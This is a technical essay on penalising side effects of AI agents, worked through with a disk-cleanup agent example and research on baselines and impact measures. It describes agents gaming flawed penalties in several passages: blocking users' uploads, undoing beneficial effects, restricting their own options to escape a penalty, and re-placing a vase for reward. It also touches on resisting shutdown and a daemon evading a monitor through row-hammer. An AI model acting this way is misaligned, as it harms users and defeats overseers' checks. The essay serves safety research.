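Computer security researchers encountered this problem decades ago. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security called noninterference, originally to stop people without clearance from learning what people with clearance were doing. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it in terms of deleting actions. Take the sequence α of everything that everyone does on a system, and let purge(α) be the same sequence with one party's actions removed. That party doesn't interfere with another if, for every sequence α and every command a that the other party might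 then issue,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a)

where run(s₀, α) is the state that the system reaches from its starting state s₀ after the actions in α.

Suppose the disk agent moves its 80 GB, and someone on the other team saves 5 GB and then asks how much space is left. The answer is 315 GB. With the agent's action purged, it would be 395 GB, so the agent has interfered. If the agent had compressed the logs instead, the answer would be 395 GB with or without the purge, and the other team couldn't tell from the answer that the agent existed.

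The same requirement would forbid the task if it applied to the agent's own users. After an hour, they would have 130 GB free if the agent did nothing and 210 GB if it compressed the logs, and the agent is run to make that difference. The specification therefore has to state whom the agent may affect. Rushby also covers policies under which one party may affect another only through a third. For instance, the operators could let the agent affect the other team's disk only by sending a request to that team's administrator. Deleting all the agent's actions from the comparison would wrongly count a move the administrator had approved as a violation, so the definition for this case keeps any action that reaches the other team through the permitted route.

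Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of the difference between judging one run and comparing several. They call the sequence of states in a run a trace. An ordinary specification, or trace property, is a set A of acceptable traces, and a system that can produce the set of traces T satisfies it if

T ⊆ A

so each trace passes or fails by itself. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if

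T ∈ H

so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which others the system can produce. Their simplest example is about response times. "The mean response time in each run is under a second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is under a second" is not, because a slow run is fine if enough of the others are fast.

If a system satisfies a trace property, so does any new version that produces only some of the old version's traces. A hyperproperty may not survive such an update. Suppose the disk agent chooses at random which of two logs to compress. A new version compresses the first log if a confidential payroll file has changed and the second if it hasn't. The old version could have produced every run of the new one, so all the history rules still hold. But anyone who can see which log the agent compressed now learns whether the payroll file changed. Clarkson and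 Schneider prove that such updates always preserve "safety" hyperproperties, those for which a finite number of partial runs is enough to show any violation.

### Checking a comparison

Two methods can make the check manageable. Rushby gives conditions on single steps that together guarantee noninterference for sequences of any length. For the disk agent and the other team, they are:

- If two states look the same to the other team, any command it issues gets the same answer in both.
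- If two states look the same to the other team, they still look the same to it after the same action in both.
- No action by the agent changes what the other team can see.

The proof works by adding one action at a time, so it holds for a year as well as for an hour.

The other method treats two copies of a system as a single system. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if two partial runs are always enough to expose a violation, checking the original system is equivalent to checking an ordinary history rule on the pair. The operators could simulate two servers that receive the same requests from users, put the agent on only one of them, and require the other team's free space to be equal on both at every moment. The simple model of the disk had at most 1,616 situations, so the pair has at most 1,616², or about 2.6 million, which a laptop can still check easily.

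Both servers have to receive the same uploads. If users add 25 GB in one simulation and 15 GB in the other, the disks will differ by 10 GB that the agent didn't cause. On the real server, only one of the two histories happens, so the operators have to predict the other. Even an exact comparison criterion may give wrong results if the prediction is poor.

### Listing what may change

Programmers have a related method that avoids the second run. A specification for a procedure usually includes a precondition, which has to be true before the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which has to be true when it ends. It can also include a frame condition, which lists what the procedure may modify and requires everything else to stay as it was:

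vᵢ(after) = vᵢ(before) for every item i not in M

where M is the list of permitted changes. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, has a "modifies" clause for this purpose. For the compression job, M might contain only the log folder. The project folder, the other team's files and everything else are then protected without anyone having to think of them. This doesn't solve every part of the frame problem, but the designer no longer has to write an endless list of things to leave alone. Barke and Murali suggest a similar default for the agent that leaks a password. If the specification permits reading and answering emails and nothing else, the leak is outside the agent's permissions even though no rule mentions passwords.

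Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, turns this default into a rule of proof. Let {P} C {Q} mean that if P is true of some piece of memory, running program C on it is safe and makes Q true when it finishes. (P here is a statement about memory, not the protected list.) The frame rule is then

from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The symbol ∗ means "and, in a separate part of memory". If a programmer proves that the compression job works correctly using only the log folder, any fact R about the rest of the disk is still true after the job runs. The proof has to cover everything the program touches, so it would fail for a job that also wrote to the project folder.

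Someone still has to decide which changes go in M, because the mathematics doesn't determine them. M can't be limited to the changes the task requires, because the task doesn't require compressed logs. Deleting the project folder would also have met the target, and the only change common to every successful plan is the lower usage figure. Putting the logs in M and leaving the project folder out is a judgement about which methods people would accept.

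Frame conditions also work best when the program is the only thing making changes. On a shared disk, a before-and-after comparison has the same problem as the protected list. Later versions of separation logic handle this by giving each of the programs running at the same time its own part of memory. The specifications that Barke and Murali collect for AI agents include a similar rule that subagents started in separate scopes must not share resources.

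A frame condition doesn't cover changes that the agent prevents. Suppose M includes the upload setting, because the agent needs to pause uploads briefly while it compresses a file. If the agent then blocks uploads permanently, every existing file stays unchanged, so the frame condition holds. Comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent would show that 100 GB of users' files are missing after five hours.

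### A definition for software agents

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a working paper on insuring agents one action at a time, uses both a comparison with doing nothing and a list. The state of the environment has an internal part and an external part. The external part consists of components that a contract designates in advance, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, security permissions and production systems. An action a is "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions. The first is that, for at least one designated component,

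Pr(next state of the component | do(a)) ≠ Pr(next state of the component | do(∅))

where do(a) means that the agent is made to take action a, and ∅ is the no-op. The definition compares probabilities, so it doesn't require the two worlds to have the same luck. The second condition is that the agent can't freely reverse the change by itself, within limits on time and cost that the contract sets.

Chen's examples of actions with side effects include payments, sent emails, database writes and code deployments, but the agent's internal reasoning doesn't count. For each such action, the contract also specifies a safer default that serves the same purpose. For example, the agent would save a draft instead of sending an email, and would record a proposal to delete a database table instead of deleting it.

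If the contract designates users' files and the other team's disk, deleting the project folder is clearly side-effect-bearing. Moving 80 GB back at 100 MB a second takes a little over 13 minutes, so the move is side-effect-bearing if the contract allows ten minutes for a reversal, but not if it allows an hour and the agent can reverse the move at no cost. Even then, the other team may run out of space while the data are on its disk.

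Chen's definition therefore leaves out some things operators would object to. It also includes things they asked for, since a payment the user requested changes a ledger as much as an unwanted one. The definition makes sense for insurance, where the aim is to find actions that could lead to a claim. An operator could use it to choose which actions to examine more closely, but would need another test to decide which of them are acceptable.

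The definition also covers only the next step. An agent that schedules a script to delete the folder at midnight changes no designated component in that step, unless the contract includes the schedule. Chen counts an action's losses up to the end of the run, but only for actions that the definition has already picked out.

### Effects that bypass the output channel

So far, the agent has affected the world only through its listed actions, but running the program also has effects. To compress 100 GB of logs, the agent would normally write the 20 GB compressed copy before removing the originals. Nobody would notice if the disk held 850 GB, but if it held 985 GB, it would fill up partway through the job and users couldn't save their work, even though the usage figure at the next check might look fine.

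Leake discusses a much more extreme case in *one shot ai delegating embedded agency and decision theory*. She remarks that a one-shot system may need to be isolated in everything but its output, even if it faithfully pursues the goal it was given. Unless the designers add something, the formal goal covers only what happens in the world after the system gives its answer, not what the system does while working it out, such as taking over other computers. The safety of the design therefore depends on a physical or software barrier that the goal doesn't describe.

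A search can use a channel that nobody designed. In an experiment reported in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors on a circuit board, keeping the circuits whose output came closest to the oscillation they wanted. One successful circuit was a radio rather than an oscillator. It used the tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, and passed them on as its output, so it did well on the output test only when those computers were nearby. The signals were an unplanned input rather than a side effect, but a designer whose model of the board left out radio waves would have missed signals entering or leaving it.

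Machine learning raises similar concerns. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a forum post about unwanted optimisers that might emerge inside a trained model, calls them "Cartesian daemons" if they keep to the intended input and output protocol and "non-Cartesian daemons" if they violate it. One example it gives of a violation is a "row-hammer" attack, in which a program flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. A judge that reads only the model's official output would not detect such an attack.

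*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why the problem is hard to remove. The usual models of rational action treat an agent like a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen. A real agent is part of the world it acts on and is made of the same kinds of parts, so it has no well-defined input and output channels. Even what counts as the agent can be unclear. If two copies run the same code, one might say that each controls only its own action or that each controls both, depending on where one draws the boundary.

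The disk agent runs on the server it cleans, and its own log files are part of the 850 GB. Its designers can model those files as part of the agent or as part of the world, and they can include processor time among its effects or leave it out. Any proof depends on these choices. For example, a proof that the agent never changes the other team's list of files doesn't establish that the list loads as quickly as before. Clarkson and Schneider mention a published security definition that deliberately leaves a similar gap by allowing information to leak through whether a program finishes.

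### Whether anyone can track every effect

Ellen, drawing on Landry's arguments, thinks that the gap between model and world can't be closed. A system would need many other circuits to work out all the physical effects of one circuit in a computer. Those circuits also have effects, which would take still more circuits to track. Making the system larger doesn't help, because the number of possible interactions between its parts and the surroundings grows much faster than the number of parts. Ellen adds that even tiny effects can matter, because feedback can amplify them.

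This objection seems right against a criterion that forbids every physical effect of running the agent. Any running processor warms the air, so only an agent that never ran could pass. But the operators don't need that criterion, because they care about files, free space and uploads. They can also often limit an effect without tracking it. For example, a server that can draw at most 500 watts can't add more than 500 watts of heat to the room, whatever it is computing.

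The discussion under davidad's post includes a more technical version of this reply. A commenter objected that a realistic model of the world would have far too many states to check, so a verifier would have to skip some or group them into coarse categories. Davidad agreed that grouping is necessary and loses precision. But he argued that a verifier can still prove a correct upper limit on the probability of a bad outcome in the detailed model. If the grouping is too coarse, the limit will be too high to justify using the plan, and the system won't release it. The guarantee covers only the model, so it doesn't answer Ellen's doubts about whether the model leaves something out.

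Restricting the criterion to the effects that matter first requires someone to be able to say what those effects are. This is fairly easy for a disk. Davidad wants to specify only the absence of catastrophe and a few limited tasks, but expects even that to take a lot of effort, because someone has to connect concepts such as "catastrophe" to the physical processes an AI system can influence.

It also assumes that the effects left out of the model won't grow into ones that matter. Another commenter on davidad's post pointed out that an AI system has to do many things with "butterfly effects" on the future to accomplish anything. Engineers rely on the assumption all the time, and it usually holds for a server, where a few seconds' delay in a nightly job rarely has lasting consequences. The assumption is less safe for markets or epidemics, where small differences can spread.

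The assumption that worries me least for a script and most for a capable agent is that nothing is searching for the omitted effects.

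## Choosing the situation to compare against

Comparing the actual state with uₜ, the world in which the agent never acts, gave sensible results for the disk. A designer could instead compare the actual state with the state on the first day, or with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. A badly chosen baseline can give an agent a reason to do harm that it would not have had if there were no penalty.

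If bₜ is the baseline at time t and d measures how far the actual state is from it, the agent's reward for each step becomes

R(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)

where λ is the penalty weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat b and d as separate choices, which makes it easier to find out which of them caused a failure. To isolate the baseline, let d be the number of gigabytes of users' files that exist in one of the two situations and not in the other. All penalties below are in these gigabytes, before multiplication by λ, unless another measure is named. The measure is too crude for a real server, but it is enough to show what each baseline does.

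### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started, so bₜ = s₀. Like the before-and-after test of the protected list, it works well only if nobody else changes anything.

If the disk agent does nothing, users have saved 20 GB of new files by the first check, 40 GB by the second and 140 GB by the seventh. The disk fills after 7.5 hours, so the difference stays at 150 GB from the eighth check on. Over the first 24 checks, the penalties add up to 3,110 GB, compared with zero if the agent blocks uploads in the first hour. The agent therefore gains by stopping people from saving their work, even if it gets no reward for keeping the disk under 800 GB.

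Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they tested for it in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Taking the sushi off the belt does not change the number of steps the agent needs. With no penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference. With the starting state as the baseline, it took the sushi away and scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, two measures of lost options that the next section explains.

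A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the starting state, did not cause interference. The agent could not get back whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choice. In a summary of the work, DeepMind Safety Research wrote that this penalty avoided interference "arguably, for the wrong reason."

### The world without the agent

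The inaction baseline is uₜ itself. Uploads that the agent doesn't block appear in both the actual state and uₜ, so they cancel out. Doing nothing therefore has a penalty of zero, while blocking uploads in the first hour has a penalty of 3,110 GB over the first day. The starting-state baseline ranks these two choices the other way round. In the restaurant, every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with the inaction baseline led to near-ideal behaviour.

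In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna gave a more formal definition of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with its task reward removed and only the penalty left, following the baseline policy (here, doing nothing) is not the best it can do. The starting-state baseline fails this test in the disk example because blocking uploads gives a lower penalty than doing nothing. The inaction baseline passes because doing nothing gives a penalty of zero, which no action can beat.

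"Without the agent" can mean two things. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that nobody ever turned the system on, while Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that is running but takes the no-op at every step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives the world without an agent transition probabilities separate from those of any action the agent could take. The distinction matters on a server, for example, where administrators may let the disk fill up if they believe an agent is looking after it, but would probably clear it themselves if no agent were installed. Comparing the agent with an idle version of itself would then credit it for work that the administrators would otherwise have done.

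The inaction baseline also has a more serious problem. Without the agent, uploads start to fail after 7.5 hours. Suppose the agent compressed the logs in the first hour and freed 80 GB. Users can now save files for another four hours, and each new file is a difference from the baseline. The table shows how many gigabytes of new files users have at each check.

| Check | Agent never acts | Agent compresses the logs | Agent compresses the logs, then blocks uploads after check 7 |
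|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 8 | 150 | 160 | 140 |
| 10 | 150 | 200 | 140 |
| 12 to 24 | 150 | 230 | 140 |
| Sum of penalties over 24 checks | 0 | 1,200 | 170 |

The agent can cut its total penalty from 1,200 GB to 170 GB by blocking uploads at about the time they would have failed without the agent, even though people wanted the space for those uploads. This is an example of offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its earlier actions to bring the world back towards the baseline.

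Krakovna and colleagues produced the same behaviour with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With no penalty, the agent almost always took the vase off and left it there, scoring 0.98. With the inaction baseline and several of the measures, it took the vase off, then put it back on the belt to break. Some measures avoided this by penalising only permanent losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty and the agent had nothing to offset.

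### Skipping only the latest action

Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline removes the reason for offsetting. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed from the actual previous state, sₜ₋₁, if the agent had taken the no-op instead of its last action. Each action therefore counts only once, when the agent takes it.

On the disk with compressed logs, a no-op in the eighth hour lets users' new files reach 160 GB. Leaving uploads open now has no penalty, and blocking them has a 20 GB penalty. Every penalty that used this baseline also did well in the vase test.

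The stepwise baseline is reset at each step to include whatever the agent has already changed. If the agent blocks uploads in the first hour, it gets a penalty of 20 GB in that hour and nothing afterwards, because uploads then stay blocked whether it acts or not. The total penalty is therefore the same whether the block lasts an hour or a year.

A delayed effect can go unpenalized. Suppose that at 18:00 the agent schedules a script to delete the only copy of the 80 GB project folder at midnight. At 19:00, every file is still there, so the penalty is zero. At midnight, the folder disappears, but it would have disappeared even if the agent had done nothing in the preceding hour, so the penalty is zero again.

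### Simulating both branches

Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by looking ahead. After each action, they take two states, the one the agent reached and the one it would have reached with a no-op, and simulate further no-ops from both. These simulations are called inaction rollouts. If dₖ is the difference between the two branches after k further steps, the penalty is

(1 − γ) · (d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …)

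with the discount factor γ from the decision model. The factor (1 − γ) makes this a weighted average, so a difference of 80 GB that starts at once and lasts forever has a penalty of exactly 80 GB. Turner and colleagues had compared the branches at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it.

With γ = 0.9, the penalty for scheduling the midnight deletion is now about 47 GB, applied at 18:00. The penalty for blocking uploads in the first hour is about 109 GB instead of 20 GB, because the rollout includes the files that users would have saved later.

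Discounting gives little weight to the distant future in the penalty, as it does in the reward. If the agent schedules the deletion for a week later, the penalty shrinks to the equivalent of about 2 kilobytes. With γ = 0.999, it would be equivalent to 68 GB. The formula allows the penalty and the reward to use different discount factors.

Rollouts also need a good model of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for predicting the results of no-ops, which is easy in a small simulated world. On the server, the model would have to include the upload rate, what happens when the disk is full, and every scheduled job. If it left out the scheduler, the agent would again receive no penalty for the midnight deletion.

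The simulated agent also stops acting after one step, which causes another difficulty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that jumps and can't plan its landing. The disk agent would have this problem if compression took two actions, one to write the 20 GB compressed copy and another to remove the originals an hour later. In the rollout after the first action, the extra copy stays on the disk forever, so the disk fills an hour early and users lose 20 GB of uploads. The agent gets a penalty for harm it was about to prevent. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction, which would fix this example if the agent does carry out the second step.

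### Why some offsetting is good

Krakovna later stopped favouring the stepwise baseline and explained why in a July 2020 forum post. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes the problem as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects. Offsetting is bad if those effects were the point of the task, but good if they were only a means to it.

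Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. It should close the door behind it to keep out the wind and burglars. With the stepwise baseline, the open door becomes the default as soon as the agent opens it. Rollouts add a penalty for whatever the wind might knock over, but the agent receives this penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel any of it.

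Krakovna's post also describes a more worrying case, in which a car accelerates towards its destination and will keep moving at the same speed if it takes no further action. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. With the rollout, the car receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome, so doing it adds no further penalty, while stopping probably would.

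The disk agent faces the same perverse choice if it has to pause uploads for an hour while it compresses a file. With rollouts and γ = 0.9, the penalty for pausing is 109 GB. Reopening uploads an hour later adds the same penalty again, because by then the default is that they stay closed. Pausing and reopening is therefore penalized twice as much as never reopening. The inaction baseline correctly penalizes the temporary pause less. Over the first day, its penalties total 150 GB for a one-hour pause and 3,110 GB for a permanent block.

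Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. In the vase test, the agent earned points for taking the vase off the belt. If it had earned points for every step with the vase intact, it would have had a reason to leave the vase off the belt. The original reward was so poor that in an early version of the test, as Krakovna explained on AXRP, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt so that it could take it off again for more points.

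For the disk, the designer could add a reward for every hour in which users can save files. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects, for instance by deleting the project folder to keep uploads open. Some tasks have no clear end state. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

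Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, argued that people want a cure for cancer because of everything patients will do with their longer lives, and that no designer can list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult and said she had no good answer.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would leave alone anything that follows from reaching its goal, but it could undo everything else. In the disk example, the files that users save in the freed space follow from the goal, so the agent would leave them alone, but it could undo a pause in uploads. This seems like the right distinction, but somebody has to draw the graph, and they say that extending the idea to tasks without a single goal state is an open problem.

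### How long the imaginary world should last

Another weakness of the inaction baseline is that it becomes harder to estimate the longer the agent runs. After a year, the designer has to say what the disk would look like if the agent had been idle the whole time. In the simple model, the disk would have been full since the first day, but in reality somebody would have bought a bigger one months ago.

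The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, so it does not have this problem. As a compromise, Krakovna's post suggests starting a new inaction baseline from the present state each time the agent earns its task reward. But she assumes that rewards are rare. The disk agent can earn one every hour, so its baseline could restart so often that it would behave much like the stepwise one.

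Restarting the baseline at each weekly review is probably a better choice for this agent. The agent would have a reason to undo its own damage during the week, and the damage would become part of the baseline only after a person had seen it. The rollouts would still have to extend past the review, or the agent could schedule deletions for the day after without penalty.

The new baseline should start from the reviewed state and then run forward with no-ops. Comparing directly with the reviewed state would bring back the interference problem, because every new upload would count as a change. A commenter on Krakovna's post pointed out that using the current state is also dangerous because the agent is running and able to avoid shutdown, so letting somebody switch it off would count as a large impact.

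### Chance and small disturbances

Random events make all these comparisons harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the folder's owner will delete it tonight. The agent shouldn't restore the folder if the owner deletes it, or delete it if the owner doesn't. The baseline therefore has to describe what the owner would have done on this particular night.

Krakovna suggested using the same random numbers in both worlds. This works in a simulator, but she called it unsatisfying because the real world has no such numbers to copy. Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing probabilities instead, an approach that Armstrong and Levinstein first suggested and that Chen's definition also takes. But matching probabilities isn't enough. An agent could restore the folder every time the owner deleted it, and delete it on one in nine of the other nights. The folder would still disappear with a probability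 of 10%, but every intervention by the agent would be wrong.

Some environments are also so sensitive that any action changes almost everything. Lindner and colleagues point out that a high penalty weight then stops the agent from acting. A low weight lets it act, but the penalty no longer distinguishes a serious side effect from the background disturbance. The problem is worse for agents that predict consequences more accurately, because they foresee more of the changes their actions cause.

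### An agent that restricts itself

A few days after Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong showed that these penalties can make an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The short route passes near the red button, so taking it changes the penalty. If the robot first disables its own southward movement for a few turns, which it never planned to use, it can't reach the red button quickly from anywhere on the route, so it can walk past with almost no penalty.

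The disk agent can do the same thing under a penalty for changes in what it could achieve. Suppose the penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, writing a 200 GB file, which is worth 1. If the agent does nothing in the first hour, 130 GB is free. It needs two more hours to make room and can write the file in the fourth hour, so the Q-value is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the agent compresses the logs in the first hour, 210 GB is free and it can write the file in the second hour, so the Q-value is 0.9. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for compression is the difference, 0.171.

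Suppose the agent combines compression with a rule that stops it from writing large files in the second and third hours. It then can't write the file until the fourth hour, so the Q-value is 0.729 and the penalty disappears. The agent would give up as much as 0.171λ in reward to set this rule, although it never meant to write the file. An hour later, setting the rule would no longer avoid that penalty. Being able to write the file soon counts as a change in the first hour but is already part of the baseline in the second, so the agent has a reason to restrict itself before the baseline changes.

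Armstrong found that the starting state and the inaction baseline can cause the same behaviour, and his follow-up traced this to the measure used for the penalty. A penalty based on what the agent could achieve depends on which actions are available to it, so the agent can change the penalty by changing its options. A penalty based only on states, such as one that counts missing gigabytes, gives it no reason to do so. The designer can treat the rule about large files as part of the state, which makes the agent formally consistent, but the agent will still set the rule.

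Only a continuous agent can do this, because a system that acts once and stops has no later choices to restrict. The restriction may be harmless or even welcome, but the penalty was supposed to detect growth in the agent's ability, and the agent can keep most of that ability while the measured value stays the same. An agent that builds a subagent can go further, and *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that this defeats every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline.

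### When doing nothing is harmful

All the baselines that use a no-op assume that doing nothing is reasonably safe. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where a no-op always leads to a crash. The car would get no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the system takes over from a human driver on a motorway, the car is already moving in the starting state.

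The disk has the same problem, but it develops more slowly. The penalty for blocking uploads shrinks as the disk fills. If the agent has not acted by the seventh check, the disk holds 990 GB and only 10 GB more will fit, so blocking uploads then has a penalty of 10 GB, compared with 109 GB in the first hour.

The designer can replace the no-op with a policy that people already trust. For the disk, this could be a script that compresses the logs when space runs low and otherwise does nothing. In the eighth hour, the script would make room for another 90 GB of uploads, so the penalty for blocking them rises from 10 GB to about 75 GB. Doing nothing would also be penalized, because the script would have acted.

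Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy by hand takes time and isn't always possible, and they consider it an unsolved problem for tasks that need continuous control. Using such a policy as the baseline also changes what the baseline means. Krakovna describes a baseline as what happens by default, so that the agent isn't blamed for events it did not cause. A trusted policy reflects what should happen, and the designer has to supply that knowledge for each task. For a disk, this takes a few lines of code, which seem well worth writing.

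In medicine, the reference can be another treatment instead of inaction. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that an action harms someone if it leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would have. The designer can fix the reference in advance or take it from a baseline policy. In their example, four patients choose between surgery and medication at two times. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but 50% of the operations turn out worse for the patient than medication would have. Surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to 25%.

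Nobody can observe what the other treatment would have done for the same patient, so Li and colleagues have to assume how closely the two outcomes are related. They recommend trying a range of assumptions because the data can't show which is right. A designer who compares the disk agent with a trusted script can observe the two outcomes if a simulator can run both.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also describes a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agent can hand any decision to a human and the baseline is the result of always doing so. The disk agent would then have to predict what the administrator would do each hour, and account for the administrator being asleep at three in the morning. It is often simpler to ask the administrator, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could treat a high penalty as a signal to request feedback instead of weighing it against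 its reward. The disk agent could wait for an answer before blocking uploads, because the disk takes hours to fill, but a car heading for a bend needs a safe policy to follow in the meantime.

### Which baseline fails where

For the disk agent, the most defensible comparison is probably the situation that would exist if the trusted script had been running since the last weekly review. The agent still needs an explicit reward for keeping uploads open, because without one it would have a reason to offset the extra uploads whenever it freed more space than the script would have.

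| Baseline | Interferes with others? | Undoes the benefits of its task? | Delayed effects | If doing nothing is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Not in the vase test | Penalised when they happen | Not affected, since it uses no no-op |
| Inaction since the start | No | Yes, unless the task reward prevents it | Penalised when they happen, and the agent gains by preventing them | Harm that inaction would also cause is free |
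| Stepwise inaction | No | No | Missed | Harm that inaction would also cause is free |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | No | Penalised in advance, with no gain from preventing them later | Harm that inaction would also cause is free |
| Trusted policy since the last review | Only where the policy would | Yes, if it does better than the policy and the task reward doesn't prevent it | Penalised when they happen, if rollouts extend past the review | Handled as well as the policy handles it |

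## Measuring the difference and setting the penalty

Counting gigabytes of users' files was enough to compare baselines, but it's a poor measure of harm. By that count, losing 80 GB of temporary files is as bad as losing the only copy of an 80 GB project, and an agent that locks every file without deleting any gets no penalty. Researchers have proposed three main alternatives, all based on what an agent could still do from each situation. The penalty also needs a weight, λ, and a badly chosen weight can make a good measure useless.

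### Counting the situations an agent can still reach

The simplest penalty of this kind depends on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of situation y from situation x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y and the maximum is over the agent's policies. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, falls as the route gets longer, and is 0 if there is no route. The penalty is then 1 − R(actual; baseline).

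This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. If the disk agent has to delete one expired log for good, deleting the project folder too adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated world where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and can still move it afterwards. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either route, so both get the maximum penalty. The agent pushed the box into the corner with every baseline they tried.

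Their solution, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all possible situations:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of situations, and the sum is over every situation s. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any situation where the box is somewhere else, so the short route now has a higher penalty. With this measure, the agent took the longer route and scored close to the maximum.

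Suppose the server has ten irreplaceable folders, and ignore everything else about it. Each folder either exists or doesn't, which gives 1,024 situations. At first the agent can reach all 1,024, because it can delete any combination of folders. Deleting one folder cuts off half of the situations, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. Deleting two gives 0.75, and deleting all ten gives 0.999. The penalty is higher for ten deletions than for one, but the last nine together add less than the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to situations that people value and learning those weights from human feedback, which could reduce this problem.

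The exact version also requires computing the reachability between every pair of situations. With 30 folders, there are about a billion situations and 10¹⁸ pairs. A practical version would have to use a sample of representative situations.

### Counting the goals an agent can still achieve

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces situations with goals. The designer chooses n auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't asked to pursue, and the penalty for an action is the average change in how well it could achieve them:

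(1/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary goal i, and ∅ is the no-op. The reasoning is that nobody can write down the correct goal in full, but an action that affects many different goals probably affects the correct one too, so the designer doesn't have to include the correct goal in the list. For example, spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Relative reachability is roughly the special case that has one goal for each situation and counts only losses.

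Ten auxiliary goals, one for each irreplaceable folder, would make the penalty the same for every deletion. But the designer has to choose the goals, and the agent has to learn a Q-value for each.

### Preparing for an unknown later task

People often care about side effects because they'll want to do something else in the same place later. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues turn this reason into a formula. The agent earns extra reward according to how well it could complete an unknown future task:

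r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the average of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the task would take. β is the weight on future tasks, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. Every possible goal state was given the same probability, and β was set as high as possible while still letting the agent finish its current task.

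This version can encourage interference. Suppose a user is about to delete a draft. Some future tasks would need the draft, so the agent can earn more by stopping the user. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that starts the future task from the baseline situation. The real agent earns the reward only when both have finished, so if they need N and N′ steps, the value is

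Vᵢ = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

If the user would have deleted the draft anyway, the second agent can't complete any task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

In a world without chance, this value is the smaller of the two agents' separate values. An agent that follows the baseline already gets the second agent's full value for every task, so no other behaviour can do better. The method therefore removes the incentive to interfere in such a world, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability. This proof doesn't cover a real server, where chance events are common.

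### Counting only losses or every change

The future-task method with a baseline gives no bonus for making a task easier. If a task would take three hours after the no-op and one hour after compression, its values at γ = 0.9 are 0.729 and 0.9, and the agent gets the smaller value, 0.729, whether it compresses or does nothing. Relative reachability also ignores improvements. Attainable utility preservation penalises them as much as losses, which seems odd, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what people want.

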